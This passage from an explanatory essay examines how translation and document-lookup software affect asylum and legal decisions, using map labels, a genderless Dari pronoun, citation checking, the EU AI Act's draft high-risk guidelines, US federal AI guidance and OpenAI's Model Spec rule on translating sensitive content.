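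Each of these labels can be correct under a clear rule. An American school that has to use federal place names needs the new one, and a Mexican school needs the old one. But neither label is neutral. That February, the White House barred Associated Press reporters from some events because the agency kept calling the water the Gulf of Mexico. In May, Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, announced that her government had sued Google. Mexico argued that the United States could rename only its own part of the gulf. Trump's order did describe an area that stops at the maritime boundaries with Mexico and Cuba, but Google's American label covers the whole gulf.

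Google treats some borders in the same way. In most countries its map shows Kashmir's disputed boundaries as dashed lines, but users in India see Kashmir inside a solid Indian border. Indian law makes it an offence to publish a map of the country that differs from the official one, so a company that wants to operate there has little choice but to show the official border.

Showing different labels in different countries lets a company obey conflicting laws and give most users the name they expect. Once the company adopts this rule, applying it is nearly mechanical, like copying the official wording of a hazard label. But the company still had to decide that governments, rather than local residents or historians, should settle names. The rule also doesn't determine which name comes first for users in other countries, or which version people in disputed territory should see. In Crimea, for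 example, a program can't apply the rule until someone decides which country the user is in.

Users who see only their own government's version may not know that there is a dispute. The double label and the dashed line are more informative, like Google Translate's paired translations of a genderless pronoun. But they take up more space, and some governments object to them for acknowledging a rival claim.

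None of this affects a driver looking for a petrol station in Houston. The distances and road layouts on the same map are facts that a surveyor can check, even though the sea's name is disputed.

### When the document has a number

Looking up a document by its number requires far less judgment than searching by subject. For example, the reference [2026] UKUT 00081 (IAC) identifies a 2026 decision of Britain's Upper Tribunal. A program given this reference compares it with those in its database and returns the matching decision, or nothing if there is no match. It doesn't have to estimate similarity, choose a cutoff or write a summary, and returning a different decision would clearly be an error.

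A lookup that returns nothing can also be useful. EIN (2026) reports that the same decision concerned two cases in which legal documents cited judgments that didn't exist. In an earlier case, a lawyer, Rahman, had relied on a judgment that ChatGPT made up, and at first insisted that it was genuine. The tribunal told lawyers to check citations against reputable sources of legal information, which is an exact lookup. A program could run that check on every citation before anyone files the document.

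Officials need the same check. The Law Platform describes a Moroccan woman who said that she had escaped a forced child marriage and years of abuse. The Home Office refused her claim, citing a country policy note from July 2021 as evidence that Morocco offered women like her enough protection. The judge couldn't find any such note. In *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, Mach (2026) reports that a Canadian federal judge found that a similar citation had undermined a decision to take away a man's refugee status. Neither report establishes that AI invented the source, and nothing connects the Moroccan case with Asylum Policy Search. An exact search for the cited sources could have exposed both problems.

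The barristers suggest two simpler alternatives for asylum work that come closer to this kind of lookup. One is the "find" function, which shows every occurrence of a word in the order it appears. A caseworker who searches for "police" may miss a paragraph that refers only to "officers", but they know which word they typed and can try another. The other is an index of, for example, the paragraphs in a transcript that mention torture. Someone or something has to choose those paragraphs, but the caseworker then reads the applicant's own answers, at least as the interpreter translated them. Both methods would probably save less time than a summary.

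A document number doesn't show whether the document supports the argument that cites it, so a person still has to read the document. The number may also not identify the version needed, because governments amend laws and update country notes. The right version depends on the legal question. In a British asylum appeal, the tribunal considers the danger at the time of the hearing, so it needs the latest country note. A court reviewing whether the Home Office acted lawfully will usually want the version that officials had when they made the decision. A request that specifies both the title and the date matches only one document.

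## How the EU, the US government and OpenAI classify translation

The British Home Office decides for itself how closely to check its asylum tools. In the European Union, the AI Act will soon require far more checking of some AI systems than of others. Whether translation software for asylum interviews falls into the stricter group depends largely on how regulators interpret the phrase "preparatory task". The US government and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, also have rules that affect translation, but they wrote them to address other problems.

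### High-risk systems and four exemptions

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and leaves most ordinary software unregulated. High-risk systems are legal, but their developers must meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. An annex lists the uses that count as high-risk in eight areas, including policing, asylum and justice. In asylum, one of those uses is helping an authority examine whether someone qualifies for protection.

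These requirements don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the start date for the eight areas as 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Lawmakers agreed to the delay in May 2026, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. By October, the standards bodies had published only one of these standards.

A system with a listed use can still escape the high-risk category. Article 6(3) lets its developer exempt it if the developer intends it for one of four kinds of task:

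- **(a) A narrow procedural task**, such as sorting incoming documents into categories or detecting duplicates.
- **(b) Improving the result of a human activity that is already complete**, such as polishing a text that someone has drafted.
- **(c) Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them**, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. The system must not replace or influence the original assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
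- **(d) A preparatory task for an assessment**, such as indexing or searching files.

One of the four is enough, but a system that profiles people, for example by predicting their behaviour or rating their reliability, never qualifies.

The Act exempts these tasks because they usually lack material influence, which it explains as an effect on "the substance, and thereby the outcome" of a decision. Translating an asylum interview can greatly influence a decision in this sense. But the Act doesn't require developers to measure how much a program's output changes decisions. They look at the kind of task instead, and a preparatory task can still affect the result.

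The key word also varies between the Act's language versions, which are equally authentic. The English version has "materially", the French has *significative*, and the German has *wesentlich*, which is closer to "substantially" or "essentially". If the EU's Court of Justice has to decide how much influence is too much, it may need to compare the versions, as it did in the butter coupon case.

### What the draft guidelines exempt

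The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives developers examples to follow. The Commission's page dates the draft to 19 May 2026. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) reported that businesses had until 23 July to suggest changes, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The Commission doesn't appear to have done so by early December.

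Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they will matter in practice. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, in its commentary *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, treats the draft as a strong sign of how the Commission and national regulators will approach the question.

The draft's clearest example of translation is in its asylum chapter. A system that transcribes interviews, translates the transcripts or produces neutral summaries is doing a preparatory task, so its developer can claim the exemption. The system loses the exemption if it suggests an outcome, advises on next steps, assesses the applicant's credibility, connects the statements to the law, or goes beyond its task by "introducing elements not contained in the applicant's statements".

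One high-risk use in policing is evaluating the reliability of evidence, which includes checking whether a document is genuine or a witness's account is consistent. Paragraph 365 places translation, transcription and search outside that use, on the ground that they work with information rather than evaluate it. Police translation therefore needs no exemption. But a consistency check may depend entirely on the translation. If the Vietnamese witness's *xanh* car becomes "blue" in English, a second program may later report that the witness got the colour wrong.

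Under paragraph 421, in the chapter on courts, search tools that only retrieve laws, judgments or other documents are generally not high-risk. But under paragraph 422, a system is likely to be high-risk if it can "assign a meaning, resolve an ambiguity, or draw legal conclusions" based on what it finds. A program that reads the facts of a case and suggests precedents would be high-risk, while one that searches a database for a keyword, or for all cases about family maintenance, would not.

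Some of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. Paragraph 422 treats identifying the relevant legal aspects of a text and summarising it as interpretation, but the draft later exempts a case-law database that summarises published decisions and search results, as narrow procedural work. Ranking raises a similar difficulty. A system that scores or ranks material for a decision is unlikely to count as narrowly procedural, but searching is one of the Act's examples of a preparatory task, and a typical AI search tool scores every passage it processes.

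The Commission also exempts software that harmonises terminology and corrects grammar in an asylum decision after the official has finished the assessment, provided it does not add reasoning or alter the outcome. Even within those limits, changing a word can matter later. Suppose a refusal letter calls the same incident a "slap" in one paragraph and a "beating" in another, because two interpreters chose different words. If the program changes both to "slap", the refusal stands, but the judge who hears the appeal will read about a milder assault. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission requires that improvements not change anyone's rights, protection or legal position. A regulator could use that condition to object to the change, and could look at the change's effects to test whether it meets the condition.

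### One pronoun in Dari

Suppose an Afghan man applying for asylum says in Dari, "My brother and sister worked in the same office, and *u* got a threatening letter from the Taliban." *U* can mean "he" or "she", so the translator has to choose. If the translation says "she", the official might conclude that the letter was about women working in offices and that her brothers were in no danger. If it says "he", the official might conclude that the Taliban were after the men of the family. If it says "they", the official may think that both siblings received threats.

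Suppose the program writes "she" when nothing else in the interview shows who got the letter. In the ordinary sense of the words, it has introduced an element that wasn't in the applicant's statements. If regulators read the draft that way, the program would not qualify for the exemption.

Its developer would have good arguments against this reading. The Commission lists translation as an exempt task, and it probably did not mean to deny the exemption to most programs that translate into English from languages with genderless pronouns. Three of the EU's official languages, Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian, have such pronouns. The draft's other examples of going too far are judging credibility and applying the law, which are parts of a caseworker's job. "Elements" may therefore mean new allegations or analysis rather than a pronoun that English grammar requires.

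The developer's best argument is that the Act classifies a system by its intended purpose. According to the European Commission, this is the use the developer describes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A company that sells a translator for interview transcripts intends it to translate them, and that purpose doesn't change if the translator adds one "she" without support in the transcript.

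This argument would probably succeed, but it would greatly weaken the condition about added elements. The condition would then restrict what a company designs and advertises its program to do, but not what the program writes in a particular case. The argument is less convincing if the company's tests show that the program nearly always writes "he" when the original doesn't specify the gender, because the company would then know that its product regularly adds information when used as intended.

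Translation would still be possible under the strict reading. A program could write "one of them got a threatening letter" and add a note that the Dari doesn't specify which sibling, so the caseworker could ask.

The program that writes "she" has also resolved an ambiguity, which is a sign of high risk under paragraph 422. That paragraph is about courts, so it would matter only if a judge used the program, perhaps in an appeal. Even then, it concerns systems that help judges research and interpret the facts and the law, but the developer could say that translation merely gives the judge access to the testimony.

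The Commission's treatment of court transcription supports the developer. The draft places transcription software outside the high-risk category even when it separates speakers, inserts punctuation and corrects legal terms. Yet punctuation can settle a question of fact, since "No, more people came" and "No more people came" contain the same words but have opposite meanings. The Commission accepts that inaccurate transcripts may affect people's rights, but it doesn't think this changes the software's purpose. It would probably take the same view of translation, though none of its court examples involves translation.

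Paragraph 398 makes it harder to regard translation as a neutral step. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system helps to examine complaints that are closely enough connected with an asylum claim. These include complaints about the fairness of the procedure, "such as the right to be heard, interpretation, or reasoning". The word "interpretation" is ambiguous. A German translator would have to choose between *Dolmetschen*, which means interpreting between languages, and *Auslegung*, which means interpreting a text such as a law. The first fits better in a list about fair procedure.

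On that reading, the Commission accepts that poor interpreting can make an asylum decision unfair. If an applicant complains that a machine translated "brother" as "sister", software that helps the authority assess his complaint is high-risk, while the translation software may be exempt. The Commission can treat the two programs differently without contradicting itself because they do different jobs. But it can't easily maintain that translating an interview has no effect on the substance of a decision.

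### Narrow exemptions and combined systems

The draft contains several safeguards against developers who claim too much. The Commission wants regulators to read all four exemptions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Osborne Clarke warned that the exemptions could be narrower than many developers expect. A regulator who read the exemptions narrowly could decide that an unsupported "she" does count as an added element.

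Developers also can't avoid the rules by dividing a high-risk product into harmless-looking parts. Under paragraphs 75 and 90, several systems count as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone. A part that performs only a narrow procedural task then loses its exemption. The draft applies this to agentic systems too.

Two tools that the draft exempts individually can together damage an applicant's credibility, even though neither assesses it. One translates interview transcripts. The other highlights word-for-word differences between an applicant's current and earlier statements, without commenting on them. If the translation tool turns the Tamil month Avani into "August" in one transcript and "September" in the next, the other tool highlights the difference, and the caseworker sees a contradiction that the applicant never made.

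If a company sold the two tools as a package for examining asylum claims, the package would probably be high-risk. This is less clear if the asylum office buys them from different companies and connects them itself. Under paragraph 76, preparatory functions stay exempt if they are "genuinely separable" from a high-risk system and don't feed into outputs that materially influence the case. Each company could say its own product was separable. The caseworker would see the same two highlighted months either way, so a regulator should look at how the office set up the tools, not only at how the companies sold them.

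General-purpose chatbots raise a similar problem, because the same program can translate an interview, compare it with an earlier one and suggest questions. A single assistant that did all this for a caseworker would be high-risk, including its translation function. If a developer markets a model for every kind of work, the Commission would also assume that it intends high-risk uses, unless all its materials clearly exclude them. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the company's advertising encourages them.

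Under paragraph 71, a developer can't obtain the exemption simply by adding a human reviewer, although the degree of human involvement can help show that a task is only preparatory. This rule is sensible for translation, because a reviewer who doesn't know Dari would approve "he" as readily as "she".

In its discussion of lie detectors, the Commission also argues that even when an official makes the final decision, the machine's output may influence it heavily because people rely too much on automated results. The same reasoning applies to translation. An official can ignore a lie detector they distrust and still consider the testimony, but if they distrust a translation, they need a new one first.

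### The argument from proportionality

The Commission wants the high-risk category to be "limited and proportionate", and there is a strong case for leaving most translation out of it. Software that scores an applicant's credibility produces a verdict on the claim, while translation software can at most influence that verdict through its wording. Regulators have limited time and should probably spend more of it on credibility scores. Compliance also costs money, and a small asylum office might give up its translation program as a result, which would hurt applicants who have no other interpreter.

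An authority that uses an exempt translation tool must still comply with EU asylum procedure, data protection law and the ban on returning people to persecution. An applicant can therefore challenge a decision based on a bad translation whether or not the AI Act treats the tool as high-risk.

Classifying by task is also practical, because a developer has to classify a system before putting it on the market, when nobody knows which sentences it will translate. At that stage, the developer couldn't apply a rule that depended on whether a particular pronoun changed a particular decision.

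The weakness in this case is that a task can be almost entirely mechanical and still affect many people. Suppose that one sentence in a thousand contains a choice that could affect a claim, and that these sentences occur independently. If *r* is that rate and *n* is the number of sentences in an interview, the chance of at least one such choice is:

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

With *r* at 0.001 and *n* at 500, the chance is about 39%. The rate is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real one, but a program that translates 99.9% of sentences without making a consequential choice can still make one in a large share of interviews. The high-risk requirements would make developers examine such problems before selling the program, so an exemption makes it less likely that anyone will measure the rate.

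The final guidelines could deal with this without making every translator high-risk. The Commission could list the Dari pronoun as an example of an added element and explain that a program keeps its exemption if it is designed to mark such additions. Programs would miss some of them, as Google's first system for genderless pronouns did, so the condition would have to require reasonable detection, not perfection. Marking additions would cost developers something, but much less than full high-risk compliance, and it would show caseworkers which sentences to ask about.

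### The American test

The US government has no comparable list of exempt tasks. Federal agencies follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), a memorandum numbered M-25-21 that the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memorandum replaced guidance from the Biden administration (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), and its main purpose is to speed up the use of AI. The White House (2025) quoted a senior technology official who blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for slow adoption.

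The memorandum still requires precautions for "high-impact" AI. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* quotes the definition, which covers AI whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as a person's civil rights. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, agencies must test such systems before using them, assess and document their impact, monitor their performance, and give people meaningful opportunities to intervene. An agency can waive some of these requirements but must disclose any waiver. If it can't reduce the risks properly, it must stop using the system.

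An appendix lists uses that count as high-impact, but the list isn't exhaustive, so an agency may also have to apply the definition. Whether the definition covers the translation of the Afghan man's statement depends on what one takes a translation to be. An agency could argue that its official decided the claim on the basis of the man's testimony, which the program merely passed on. His lawyer could reply that the official read only English sentences written by the program, and that if the decision rested on them, the program's output was a principal basis for it.

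The lawyer has the better argument when the translated statement is the main evidence and nobody who knows Dari has checked it. The agency's argument is stronger if a qualified translator has reviewed the English version or the official has other strong evidence. The same program can therefore be high-impact in one office and not in another under the American definition. This accounts for differences in the program's influence better than a fixed list of tasks does, but it leaves much of the judgment to the agency that wants to use the program.

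The American threshold, "a principal basis", is also harder to meet than the EU's threshold of material influence. If the letter from the Taliban were one of ten pieces of evidence, the pronoun might change the outcome without the translation being a principal basis for the decision. However, the EU exempts interview translation as a type of task, and the American definition contains no such exemption.

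The memorandum differs from the European draft in two other ways that could matter for translation. Its requirements apply to the AI function, not to the whole information system around it, so an agency has less reason to examine what happens when one tool's translation becomes another's input. It also excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors and map navigation. A "translate" button in a word processor might fall under that exclusion, but a separate translation program built on the same model would not.

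Neither the EU rules nor the US rules cover every translation in an asylum file. The European category covers systems that authorities use or that others use on their behalf, and the American memorandum covers AI that federal agencies develop, use or acquire. A statement that an applicant or lawyer translates with a chatbot before submitting it falls outside both. The tribunal in the British case about political activity in Egypt received a ChatGPT translation this way.

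### OpenAI's rule for content the user supplies

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, addresses translation because OpenAI has to decide whether a model that shouldn't write certain harmful material may still translate it. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a summary of the February 2025 version, lists a rule that the model should comply with requests to "transform restricted or sensitive content". Restricted content includes dangerous information and sensitive personal data. TechYes gave translating a sentence about drugs as an example of a permitted transformation. The model must refuse to create or transform prohibited content, which in that version meant sexual material involving minors.

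OpenAI revises the Model Spec regularly, so the wording may have changed since. The company said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would no longer announce every update in a blog post and would keep the latest version on a dedicated website. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still describes the document as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour.

The rule helps asylum seekers, whose statements often describe torture or rape and name the people responsible. A model that refused to handle such material would be useless to them. Translating a statement does not expose the applicant to any new material, since the applicant wrote it.

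The rule makes most sense if a translation gives users only what they already had. That is nearly true when someone translates their own letter into another language, but much less true when someone pastes in a text they can't read. A person with bomb-making instructions in a foreign language can't follow them until a model translates them. The caseworker with the Dari statement also needs a translation to understand the text, though for an innocent reason, and the translation adds the sex of the person who received the letter, which the original didn't contain.

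A rule about whether a model may translate something doesn't settle what it should do when the target language requires information that the original lacks. OpenAI could address this separately by having its models point out such gaps. Users can already ask for this, but someone translating from Dari would first need to know that it has one word for both "he" and "she".
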